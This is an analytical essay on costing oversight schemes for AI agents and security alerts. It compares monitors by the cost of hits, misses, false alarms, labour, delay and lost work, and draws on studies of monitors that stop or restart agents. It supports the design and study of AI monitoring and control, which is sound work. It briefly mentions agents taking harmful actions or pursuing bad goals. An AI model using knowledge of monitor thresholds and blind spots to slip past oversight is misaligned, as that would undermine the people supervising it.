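The cost of hits can reverse a choice between schemes, as in this invented example. An organisation's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each miss takes 6 staff-hours to repair. The organisation is choosing between two schemes. Both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and each false alarm takes 10 minutes to dismiss.

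Scheme A catches 900 harmful actions. Each time, it suspends the agent's whole session while engineers investigate, which takes 5 hours. Scheme B catches only 800, but it blocks just the harmful command and asks a reviewer to approve a safer one, which takes half an hour. Checking an action takes the equivalent of 0.001 hours under either scheme.

| Cost in staff-hours | No oversight | Scheme A | Scheme B |
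|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, at 6 hours | 6,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| False alarms, at 10 minutes | 0 | 1,665 | 1,665 |
| **Total for errors only** | **6,000** | **2,265** | **2,865** |
| Hits, at 5 hours or half an hour | 0 | 4,500 | 400 |
| Checking every action | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total for everything** | **6,000** | **7,765** | **4,265** |

If we count only errors, A is the best choice and saves 3,735 hours compared with no oversight. If we count all four outcomes, B is the best choice, and A takes 1,765 hours more than no oversight. The hours spent on hits are enough to make A worse than no oversight, since its total would still be 6,765 hours without the time spent on checking.

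Each of A's hits takes 5 hours and avoids 6 hours of repairs, so it saves only 1 hour. A's 900 hits save 900 hours, less than the 1,665 hours that staff spend on its false alarms. Even a perfect monitor would not make A's response worthwhile, because its 1,000 hits would take 5,000 hours and the checks another 1,000, the same total as with no oversight. An evaluation that counted only errors would record zero hours for this monitor.

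The thresholds lead to the same conclusion. Stopping a harmless action costs a sixth of an hour, so the threshold is 1/7, or 14.3%, for A and 1/34, or 2.9%, for B. If hits had zero cost, it would be 2.7% for both. About 8.3% of A's alarms are real, well below its threshold, so responding to all of them costs more than ignoring them. About 7.4% of B's alarms are real, well above its threshold.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a similar condition for weather warnings, where protecting against a storm costs the same whether or not it arrives. The condition implies that acting on warnings costs less than never acting only if the share of warnings that come true exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. For AI oversight, the savings must also cover the cost of running the oversight.

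A's monitor is still the better one. If the organisation could combine it with B's half-hour response, the total would be 3,715 hours, the lowest of any option. The comparison of errors ranked the monitors correctly, but the total also includes the time spent on responses. The organisation could also keep A's response and raise the cutoff, so that engineers investigate only the alarms most likely to be real.

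B's cost is low only if the half-hour response is enough, and it would not be enough if the agent had already done other damage in the session.

### Small costs can still change a ranking

In the comparison of A and B, a hit costs up to five-sixths as much as a miss. But a ranking can also change when hits cost far less, because every hit adds to the total, while an extra miss affects the comparison only where one scheme catches something the other doesn't.

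Suppose two schemes each face 1,000 harmful commands and raise the same number of false alarms, with the prices from the database example, where a miss costs $10,000. The first scheme catches 900 commands at $200 each, and the second catches 885 at $10 each. Misses alone cost $1,000,000 under the first scheme and $1,150,000 under the second. Hits add $180,000 to the first and $8,850 to the second, which makes the second cheaper by about $21,000. The thresholds for the two schemes are still almost identical, at 0.102% and 0.100%.

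Running costs can have the same effect. *StopLoss* (2026) studies monitors that stop an agent early when it is likely to fail, to save the cost of finishing the run. Stopping early lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of execution cost saved exceeds the share of successful runs lost plus the monitoring cost as a share of the original execution cost. In one test, Claude Opus 5 as the monitor saved 16% of the original execution cost, but its checks added 44.9%, and the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. In another, the agent's complete runs cost $28.44, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, and checks by the paper's own small monitor cost $0.44.

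All these totals are averages, and an organisation may care more about its worst months. Stephenson gives an example in which a freezing day occurs about once in 30 days, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the forecaster can catch more freezing days by accepting more false alarms. The average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the losses in unusually bad months are lowest at 23%. An operator that could not withstand several misses close together might reasonably set its threshold below the formula's.

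### Whether two numbers are enough

One objection to using four costs is that the threshold depends on only two differences between them. An evaluator can therefore set the costs of hits and correct passes to zero without changing the threshold, if they also adjust the other two costs.

Elkan showed that an evaluator can add a constant to every entry in a cost table, or multiply every entry by the same positive number, without changing the best decisions. Any table that meets the two conditions can therefore be rewritten with a correct pass at 0 and a false alarm at 1. For the database command, a miss is then 1,000 and a hit is 20.

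Ling and Sheng describe a further step. If an action is harmful, the only possible outcomes are a hit and a miss, so subtracting the same amount from both cannot change which decision is cheaper. Subtracting 20 gives a hit at 0 and a miss at 980. The same reasoning allows a separate subtraction for harmless actions. The equivalent table is:

| Outcome | Original cost | Equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
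| Hit | Hit | 0 |
| Miss | Miss | Miss − hit |
| False alarm | False alarm | False alarm − correct pass |
| Correct pass | Correct pass | 0 |

Putting these entries into the formula gives the same threshold as before. Ling and Sheng assume that costs are the same for every case. When costs vary, as with payments of different sizes, an evaluator can do the subtraction separately for each case.

The equivalent table also ranks schemes correctly if they use the same response. Suppose A's monitor and B's monitor both use the half-hour response, so a miss costs 5.5 hours in the equivalent table. Leaving aside the cost of checking, that table gives totals of 2,215 hours with A's monitor, 2,765 with B's and 5,500 with no oversight. The true totals are 2,715, 3,265 and 6,000. Each is 500 hours higher because the subtraction removed half an hour for each of the 1,000 harmful actions, whether or not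 the scheme caught it.

With B, staff spend 1,665 hours on false alarms and 400 on hits. The equivalent table shows no time for hits, so a manager who used it to set a budget would be 400 hours short.

The method fails when the responses differ. Subtracting 5 hours for A and half an hour for B gives totals of 1,765 and 2,765 hours. A's total then looks 1,000 hours lower than B's when it is actually 3,500 hours higher, because the subtraction removed 5,000 hours from A's total and only 500 from B's. Subtracting the same amount from both schemes would keep the comparison fair, but at least one would then have a nonzero hit entry. Subtracting 5 hours from both, for example, would make the hit entry 0 for A and −4.5 for B.

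It is safer to use two numbers, the saving per hit and the extra cost per false alarm, when each scheme's savings are measured against no oversight, which costs 6,000 hours regardless of the scheme being considered. A saves 1 hour on each of 900 hits but loses 1,665 hours to false alarms and 1,000 to checking, for a net loss of 1,765 hours. B saves 5.5 hours on each of 800 hits and has the same losses, for a net gain of 1,735 hours. These results match the full totals.

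*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* mentions a formula of this kind, the benefit of hits minus the costs of false alarms and monitoring, as one option for choosing a cutoff. Its experiments limit the false-alarm rate instead and do not measure these costs. The formula is right only if the benefit of a hit already has the cost of the response subtracted. Crediting A with the full 6 hours of avoided repairs per hit would make its loss of 1,765 hours appear to be a gain of 2,735.

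### Full damage for misses and nothing for hits

Setting the cost of a hit to zero while counting the full damage of each miss is a mistake. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) provides a recent example. It studies a model that uses data from wearable devices to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The paper's cost model is deliberately simplified and covers a single year.

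A false alarm costs $690, for a confirmatory test and a doctor's assessment. In the variant with the lowest stroke risk, a miss costs $1,123, because it carries a 2.5% chance of a stroke that costs $44,929 to treat. A hit leads to the same test and assessment, then medication, another visit and a risk of bleeding from the medication, which add up to about $4,116 using Bench's figures.

Bench then sets the cost of a hit to zero to study the net consequences of incorrect decisions. But it subtracts nothing from the $1,123 cost of a miss, so that figure isn't a net cost. The resulting threshold is 690/(690 + 1,123), or 38%. If treatment were free and prevented every stroke, a hit would cost only the test and assessment, and the threshold would be 690/1,123, or 61%.

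At the full $4,116, a hit costs more than a miss, so the table fails Elkan's second condition. It still fails in the variant with the highest stroke risk, where a miss costs $2,471. By the table's figures, the cheapest policy would be never to follow up a positive result. That would be terrible medical practice, because the table counts a year of medical bills and puts no value on a patient's life or health. Bench cautions that a lower economic cost doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome for patients. Setting the cost of a hit to zero hides the problem, because the formula then gives a plausible threshold of 38%. With all four costs filled in, the evaluator would see that the cost of a missed case is far too low and would have to add the harm to the patient before choosing a threshold.

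## Measuring review and investigation labour

The labour figures in the examples so far, such as five minutes of an engineer's time for a false alarm and an hour and forty minutes for a hit, were assumptions. An organisation can replace them with its own measurements. Most published evidence comes from security operations centres, and much of it consists of estimates or measurements of something other than working time.

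### From a list of steps to two averages

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of analysts' labour by multiplying the time each grade of analyst spends on an alert by that grade's hourly cost. The hourly rates come from US wage statistics and include taxes and benefits. A junior analyst costs $59.40 an hour, a mid-level analyst $78.00 and a senior analyst $100.60.

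To fill in a cost table this way, an organisation has to time hits and false alarms separately. It first lists the steps that can follow an alarm. Usually somebody triages the alarm (decides whether it needs attention), and may then escalate it, investigate, contain the problem and repair the damage. For a sample of alarms, staff record the minutes they spend on each step and note at the end whether the alarm was a hit. An alarm that never reaches a step counts as zero minutes for that step. If one false alarm in 20 goes to a second analyst for ten minutes, escalation adds half a minute to the average false alarm.

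The times below are invented, and the costs use Casoria and colleagues' rates, with the senior analyst's rate also applied to the engineer.

| Step | Who does it | Minutes per false alarm | Minutes per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Junior analyst | 4 | 6 |
| Escalation | Mid-level analyst | 0.5 | 10 |
| Investigation | Mid-level analyst | 0.5 | 60 |
| Containment | Senior analyst | 0 | 15 |
| Repair | Senior engineer | 0 | 45 |
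| **Total time** | | **5** | **136** |
| **Total cost** | | **$5.26** | **$197.54** |

Labour is measured in staff-minutes, so two analysts on a half-hour call count as 60. Time that a case spends waiting in a queue counts as zero, although the delay may itself be harmful. The averages should be means, because a mean multiplied by the number of cases gives the total labour. A median would barely reflect the few very long investigations that may account for most of it.

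### Estimates that merge hits and false alarms

Many published estimates give one figure for all alerts. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports estimates from staff at security operations centres that a junior analyst spends about ten minutes on an alert and the next tier spends up to two hours. If half of all alerts need the extra two hours and labour costs $70 an hour, the average alert costs about $80. But an alert that the junior analyst closes costs about $12, and one that goes further costs about $152. If the escalated alerts were the hits and the rest were false alarms, the average would overstate the cost of a false alarm nearly sevenfold and understate the cost of a hit by almost half.

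Other estimates cover only one of the two outcomes. An analyst interviewed for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) suggested evaluating a tool by adding up the staff time spent on its false positives and converting it to dollars. This leaves out the work that follows a true positive.

Casoria and colleagues do the reverse, assuming that software filters out the false alarms, so that 1,000 alerts a day lead to 208 investigations, all of real incidents. They assume each incident takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on its severity. These assumptions imply about 69 staff-hours a day, at a cost of roughly $4,800, whereas the analyst's formula would put that cost at zero.

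The 10, 30 and 60 minutes come from professional experience. Casoria and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort and that industry figures mostly give elapsed time. The researchers leave out containment and recovery because this work varies widely between organisations, involves other teams and can take weeks. Their figures therefore omit what may be the largest part of the labour a hit requires.

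### Benign triggers and failed attacks

Before a team can calculate separate averages, it must decide which alarms are hits. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. One analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". An analyst at another centre said that most alarms were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had an acceptable explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that knowingly runs old versions.

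Some interviewees used the term "false alarm" only for cases where no real security event had occurred. In one example, a customer sold a kind of table called a "drop table", which is also a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

Alahmadi and colleagues infer from interviews, without counting alarms, that the analyst's 99% consists mostly of benign triggers. In their separate survey, one practitioner reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200.

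Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, did count them. They analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre with a security team of nine. They also had reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which fell in the period covered by the alerts. For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, they looked for the cause of each:

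| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The benign triggers include about 2.7 million alerts from security tests by outside companies working with the centre and 2.6 million that mostly reported failures in the logging system. Yang and colleagues counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence, so the true share may be higher.

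The false share of these alarms depends almost entirely on how a team classifies them. If only successful attacks count as hits, the false share is 99.99%. If failed attempts also count, it falls to 73%. A team that only wants to know whether the rules work as written might count benign triggers as correct too, which would lower it to 24%.

In a cost table, benign triggers belong with the false alarms, because the action is harmless and stopping it prevents no harm. A monitor that flags every deletion of a database table produces a benign trigger whenever the engineer wants the table deleted. Counting benign triggers separately is still useful, because the remedy is usually an exception for the known behaviour, whereas other false alarms may require a better detector.

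Failed attacks are harder to classify. At the security operations centre studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025), an event counts as an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. That rule may suit customer reporting, but it causes problems in a cost table, because an attack may have failed only because the scheme stopped it. Yang and colleagues identified failed attempts from alerts that an automatic system had blocked, so some of those attacks might otherwise have succeeded. If blocked attacks counted as false alarms, a scheme that stopped every attack would appear to have no hits.

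A better test is what would have happened if the scheme had let the action through. If the action would have done harm, stopping it is a hit. If it would have failed anyway, perhaps because the agent had no permission to delete the table, letting it through would have done little harm. Such cases need their own row of costs, just as Lee and colleagues gave probes a lower damage cost than other attacks. Catching an AI agent's failed attempt may still be useful, since it can reveal that the model is pursuing a bad goal.

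Sometimes only an investigation can show whether an apparent attacker is a real one. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

### Counting cases instead of alerts

The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 alerts. At $200 per hit, the total cost is $222,800 if each alert counts as a hit, but $600 if each attack does. The team needs to group alerts with the same cause into one case and record the labour for each case.

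Grouping also matters when an investigation fails to find the source of the problem. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined alerts at a large internet company, many of which the researchers chose because the company's existing system had investigated them poorly. About 40% of the alerts recurred often, some for more than a week, which suggests that nobody had found how the attackers got in. If a team recorded each recurrence as a new hit, a series of quick but inadequate investigations would appear to take little labour. Assigning the recurrences to the original case shows the total labour spent on it.

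Multiplying the number of alerts by a standard time can also give impossible results. After automatic blocking, the research centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 2,300 staff-hours, but nine people working eight hours each have only 72. Even if they did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds per alert. The analysts clearly do not open every alert, so a team also has to record what share it opens. An unopened alert takes no labour, but it counts as a miss if the action that triggered it was harmful and nothing else stopped it.

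### Working time and elapsed time

Yang and colleagues found that investigations of successful attacks lasted 53 days on average, and the longest took 253 days. These figures measure elapsed time, and only 28 attacks had usable dates.

One attack in November 2021 shows how different elapsed time and working time can be. The attacker got into a server at 3:42 a.m. through a database account with no password, and the first alert came two minutes later. At 7:11 an analyst noticed and cut the server off from the network. About an hour later the team confirmed that a downloaded file was malicious, and by the evening it had blocked outside access to the database service on some other servers. The analysts then needed other teams' help to recover a copy of the compromised server, which wasn't ready until 23 December. By then the investigation had been open for 43 days, but the published timeline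 doesn't include the hours worked.

Treating elapsed time as labour could greatly overstate the cost of an investigation. Fifty-three calendar days contain about 38 working days, or 304 hours, which would cost about $24,000 for one mid-level analyst. If the analyst spent only 20 of those hours on the case, the cost would be $1,560.

Timing only one analyst would often miss part of the work. Of the 107 reports that named the staff involved, 65% listed two or more analysts. Responding to some attacks involved six or seven people, including network administrators at other institutions.

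Missed attacks can also require investigation. Of the 11 successful attacks during the alert study, four triggered no network alerts. The team learned of them from users or other sources, and they still had to be investigated. If an attack would eventually require the same labour however it was discovered, that labour belongs in both the hit and the miss entries. Adding it only to hits would make intervening look less worthwhile than it is.

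### Correct interventions that need no analyst

Stopping an attack can also take almost no labour. In the later period, the research centre's automatic system handled 44.9% of alerts without an analyst, for example by blocking the address that triggered the alert. About 61% of these alerts came from failed attempts. The other 2.5 million had benign triggers, such as scans by security companies, so the system also intervened many times against harmless activity.

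Automatic blocks and full investigations need separate averages because a combined one would be misleading. If analysts spent 100 hours on each of the three successful attacks, the average labour across those attacks and the 3.9 million blocked attempts would be about a quarter of a second per hit. That figure would be useless for estimating the labour required for either kind of response.

The running cost of an automatic system should also include staff time spent on work other than handling individual alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described writing detection rules, reviewing past alarms with customers and adjusting the rules to reduce noise.

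Checking an AI investigator's work also takes staff time. Li and colleagues' system uses a language model to trace how an attack began, which takes under four minutes and costs about ten cents per alert. Staff at the company check a sample of ten cases a day. If each check took 15 minutes, they would spend 2.5 hours a day on checks, which would cost far more than the roughly one dollar needed to run the model on those ten cases.

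Li and colleagues say that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert without the system. This is a rough estimate at best, because it comes from a questionnaire completed by ten practitioners, and nobody timed their investigations. The range also doesn't match the published answer options for the length of an investigation, where the nearest was "10–30" minutes. "10–20" was an option only for the time the system saves.

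### How much more work a real attack takes

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of hits and false alarms. The researchers watched five junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. Because real attacks were too rare, the researchers replayed the network traffic of ten attacks and mixed the resulting alerts with ordinary ones. They then counted each analyst's actions, such as opening a log or checking whether an address was known to be malicious.

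The median investigation took eight actions for a successful attack and four for any other alert. Analysts could often dismiss a harmless alert as soon as they found one decisive fact. In 24 investigations, for example, they did so because the server had replied that the requested page did not exist. They gathered more evidence for real attacks, using outside tools to look for signs of an attack in 80% of these investigations, compared with 35% of the others.

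In a second experiment, four other analysts used a tool that organised the investigation and filled in some information automatically. The median was 5.5 actions for successful attacks and still four for other alerts. Better tools can therefore reduce the labour for hits without changing the labour for false alarms, so an organisation should repeat its measurements after it changes its tools.

These results suggest that hits take more work even at the first stage, but they do not give a cost, because an action might take five seconds or five minutes. All nine analysts were interns with about three months' experience, and the centre grouped failed attacks with the harmless alerts. The study also stopped when a junior analyst escalated a case, so it left out most of the steps that make hits expensive. In the invented example above, if triage took eight minutes for a hit, double the four minutes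 for a false alarm, the $198 total would rise by only about $2.

None of these studies reports measured staff-minutes for the whole process, separately for hits and false alarms. The wider literature offers little help. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or field use. Until better data exist, an organisation's own records of even ten or twenty hits are probably a better guide than a survey by a company that sells security tools, provided the organisation reports how few cases it had.

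### Rules that create work

The amount of labour also depends on how precisely a rule describes the behaviour it is meant to detect. Teuwen and Zambon studied about 30 million alerts from two organisations' networks over 390 days, during which the security operations centre reported 42 incidents. Most rules that fired did so less than once a day on average, and a small minority of rules caused most of the alerts.

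One noisy rule flagged any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites, even if the server did not have it installed. Teuwen and Zambon suggest waiting for the server's reply and raising an alert only if it granted access. They estimated that, among nine rules for detecting attacks on Log4j, a widely used logging program, those that checked whether the attack had succeeded raised 36% fewer unnecessary alerts. Limiting repeated alerts cut the number by 99%. Rules that looked for an indirect sign of an attack tended to raise more alerts, as did some broad rules written to catch variations of an attack.

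An analyst then rewrote some of the noisiest rules, and the centre ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new rules raised about 167,000 fewer alerts, a 98% reduction. On a standard set of test data, they still detected all the kinds of successful attack the old rules had caught, but they no longer reported a failed attempt to guess a password. A team that counts alerts about failed attempts as hits would therefore have to count some of the missing alerts as new misses.

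The labour saved may also be much less than 98%. Teuwen and Zambon measured workload by the number of alerts, but an analyst who recognises a burst of 1,000 identical alerts might close them all at once. Removing 999 of them would then save very little time. To find out how much labour a new rule saves, a team has to compare staff-minutes before and after the change.

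## Measuring delay and lost work

An intervention can take up far more time than staff spend handling it. Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent's database command at 2:00 p.m., and the engineer opens the request at 2:40 and approves it at 2:45. The engineer spent five minutes on the request, but the agent waited 45. If the scheme had ended the session instead, the agent might have had to repeat an hour of work. If the engineer had started a five-hour investigation at 1:55, the request would have waited until the evening.

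The 45 minutes are the time until a decision, the repeated hour is lost work, and the hours until the evening are the delay that one case causes for another. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human review, similarly separates the fixed cost of processing an escalated task from a congestion cost that rises with the number of tasks in the queue.

The evaluator should count each hour a request waits in the queue only once, either under the request or under the investigation that kept the engineer busy. Counting it under the investigation is more useful for comparing schemes, because a scheme with shorter investigations would avoid the delay.

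### Time until a decision

A team can measure the delay by logging when the alarm occurred, when a reviewer opened it, when the reviewer decided, and when the agent resumed work. The recorded length of an investigation is a poor substitute for these times because a team may contain an attack within hours but keep the case open for weeks. How much harm an hour's delay does depends on who needs the result. Pausing an overnight job for 45 minutes may do no harm if the job still finishes before morning.

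Delay can also make a response useless. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action would remain easy to undo. If the wait is longer, the system must refuse the action. Under that rule, a long queue also causes the system to refuse harmless actions.

### Running both choices from the same saved state

Lost work is harder to measure, because nobody sees what a stopped agent would have done next. Stopped runs also differ in other ways from runs that a monitor left alone, so comparing the two groups does not show how much work was lost. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined seven models that had each attempted the same 500 software issues. Given one failing run and one successful run, a score based only on how often other models failed the issue identified the failing run 92% of the time.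 Monitors that read the first 20 steps of the agent's work were right about 63% of the time, and added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for the issue and the model. A monitor's alarms therefore tend to fall on hard issues and weak models, where a retry is also likely to fail.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the agent's state at the moment of the alarm and running both choices from there. *SWE-Shift* (2026) uses this procedure to test how coding agents cope when a task changes midway. It saves the agent's conversation, files, controller state, available tools, settings and step counters, and restores them all twice. To evaluate an oversight scheme, the evaluator would let one copy continue and intervene in the other. The differences in finishing time, compute used and success are the effects of intervening at that point. Agents behave partly at random, so the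 evaluator should run each copy several times. Both copies need to run in an isolated environment, because the one that continues may carry out the harmful action.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated household tasks. From each saved point, they compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program and quitting. Where a monitor put the risk of failure above 70%, handing over was the best choice at 46% of the points and quitting at 48%. The expert could rescue some of these runs but not others, so an operator could not choose the best response from the failure score alone.

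The researchers then trained a controller on the measured outcomes and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. It handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that responded only to the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. Collecting both outcomes took about twice as much computing as letting the agent continue, but in a separate test, a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the improvement.

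### Why elapsed time is a poor measure of lost work

The simplest estimate of lost work is the time the agent had spent before the scheme stopped it. Akewar and Ranjan (2026) show in *RippleCP* that this estimate can be far too high. They simulated crashes in a coding agent's work on 12 software tasks and compared recovery with and without a checkpoint, a saved copy the agent could return to. Across the ten tasks the agent solved, the first checkpoint protected an average of 156.5 seconds of work but saved only 100 seconds. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time.

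After a crash, the agent works out a solution again rather than repeating its old steps, and it may finish faster. Measuring lost work by the time it originally took would therefore overstate the loss by more than half in the first case and show a loss in the second where there was none. These runs had only three or four steps, with most of the work in the first step, and the agent may lose more on longer tasks. The checkpoints also left out running processes and open tool sessions, which an agent might have to set up again.

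Lost work also depends on what the scheme keeps. An agent that only has to retry one blocked command loses less than one whose session ends. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail, and the same model started over in a fresh run. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B, with the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

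| Response to an alarm | Falsely stopped runs that then failed | Tasks solved | Extra computing, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 66.6% | – |
| Restart from scratch | 27.5% | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 8.8% | 71.8% | 43.8% |

When the earlier edits were available, a false alarm was about a third as likely to make the user lose a solved task. But responding to alarms this way used more computing, partly because the system let the agent finish its edits before stopping it.

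### A break-even false-alarm rate for robots

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons from saved states. They studied two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. During 1,562 runs, they saved the state of the robot and the model every eight or ten steps. They then restored many of these states and ran 128,340 continuations, in which the robot either carried on or first made a scripted recovery movement, such as letting go of an object and backing away.

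A state counted as recoverable if the chance of success from it was at least 50% by a cautious estimate. One model failed 66 of its runs on the main test. Of those runs, 14 had a recoverable state if the robot could only carry on, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery movement. The last recoverable state typically came at about step 44 if the robot could only carry on and about step 64 with both options. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, flagged failing runs at step 133 on average.

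Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also asked whether it was worth stopping the robot after an alarm, resetting the scene and starting again. They calculated these costs from the records of ordinary runs, using the cost of one reset as the unit. In this calculation, a hit stops a run that would have failed, and a false alarm stops one that would have succeeded. The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate at which the two effects cancel out:

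break-even rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*H* × *c* × (*T* − *t*)] / [1 − *c* × *u* + *N*]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the no-progress monitor |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail without intervention | 13.7% |
| *H* | Share of failing runs the monitor flags | 87.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one step of robot time | 0.00103 resets |
| *T* | Length of a failing run if nobody stops it | 220 steps |
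| *t* | Average step at which the monitor flags a failing run | 133 |
| *u* | Steps a falsely stopped run still needed to succeed | 54 |
| *N* | Average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.297 resets |

The first bracket is the ratio of failing runs to successful ones, 0.159. It is included because savings come from failing runs and false alarms from successful ones.

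The second bracket is the average saving per failing run. Stopping a failing run 87 steps early saves robot time equal to 0.09 resets, and the monitor flags 87.9% of these runs, so the average saving is 0.079 resets. The bracket leaves out the reset itself because a failing run needs one anyway.

The last bracket is the net loss from a false alarm. The operator performs one unnecessary reset, saves the 54 steps that the stopped run still needed, and then completes the task from a fresh start. The total is 1 − 0.056 + 0.297, or 1.241 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 hits.

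These values give a break-even rate of 1.0%. The researchers tuned the monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the cost per completed task by 0.084 resets, or 28%, compared with never intervening.

Even if a monitor flagged every failing run at the first step (*H* = 1, *t* = 0), the operator could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3% with this model and 2.0% to 2.4% with the other, depending on when the false alarms occur. The limits are low because few runs failed and because the researchers assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Restarting a software agent may cost much less, so an evaluator should reuse the formula but recalculate the percentages. The result for the no-progress monitor was fairly robust, however. Acting on its alarms still cost more than ignoring them when the researchers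 valued robot time five times as highly.

The usual ways of judging monitors gave much more favourable results than comparing costs did. The researchers tested 15 combinations of monitors and conditions, and applied five measures of detection or timing to each. The monitor passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 combinations had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Because the verdicts came from overlapping data, 61 out of 75 describes only these tests. The detection measures were also weak because every failing run lasted until the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could perfectly separate failing runs from successful ones once they had ended.

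Using the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the extra losses from acting on alarms to between a third and a thirteenth of their size. Still, no monitor was clearly worthwhile on the main tests. In other tests with a deliberately weakened robot, which failed more often, one monitor reduced losses in three of six evaluations.

### What records of restarts could not establish

Jain and Vedam tried to learn from existing records whether coding agents should restart. Their full study covered 194 runs on 19 issues in SymPy, a mathematics library, but it had no pairs of runs that started from the same partly finished state. To judge a restart after 16 of 30 model calls, they used the runs still unfinished at that point to estimate how often continuing would succeed, and they estimated the success of restarting by how often fresh runs on the same issue finished within 14 calls.

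GPT-5.6 Luna's apparent gain of 2.3 percentage points came from one run on one of seven issues. That run was unfinished after 16 calls and later failed. The other four runs on that issue succeeded within 14 calls, so a restart seemed to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Averaged over all the issues, the gain is 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.3 percentage points. The same rule would have cut a DeepSeek model's success rate from 69% to 26%, because many of its successful runs needed more than 16 calls.

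Further tests did not settle the question. On seven new issues, Luna finished every run by call 15, so no runs were left to restart. On five harder issues, all 25 runs were unfinished at call 16, but no fresh run had succeeded within 14 calls.

The records left every comparison between continuing and restarting unresolved. With Jain and Vedam's method, showing that an action succeeds less than 10% of the time takes 42 failures in a row for a single comparison, and 90 when there are 156 comparisons, but they had at most five runs per issue for each model. The records also could not show how useful a monitor would be if it read the agent's work, because the analysis used only the issue and the number of calls.

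Jain and Vedam tested one intervention directly. When an agent repeatedly produced invalid responses, they kept its files but gave it a fresh conversation. None of 20 runs with this intervention succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average run took 513 seconds instead of 310.

### How one long investigation delays other cases

Comparisons from saved states measure what an intervention does to one run, but they miss its effect on other cases waiting for the same reviewer. A standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the mean wait when one reviewer handles alerts that arrive at random:

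mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the average number of alerts per hour, and S is the time the reviewer spends on an alert, which varies from one alert to the next. E[S²] is the average of S². The load, ρ, is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which equals λ times the average of S.

Suppose two alerts arrive per hour. Hits make up 2% of them and take 5 hours each, while the rest take 10 minutes. The table compares this with an evaluation that assumes every alert takes 10 minutes.

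| | Hits take 5 hours | Hits priced at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 15.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Load, ρ | 53% | 33% |
| E[S²], in hours squared | 0.527 | 0.028 |
| Mean wait | 67 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The average labour per alert rises by 58%, but the mean wait becomes 27 times as long. The derivation in lecture notes from TU Eindhoven helps explain why. A new alert waits for the reviewer to finish the current case and then handle the alerts already in the queue. The reviewer spends a fifth of all time on hits, so one alert in five arrives during an investigation, which has two and a half hours left on average. This alone adds half an hour to the average wait for the current case to finish. More alerts build up meanwhile, and clearing them raises the mean wait to 67 minutes.

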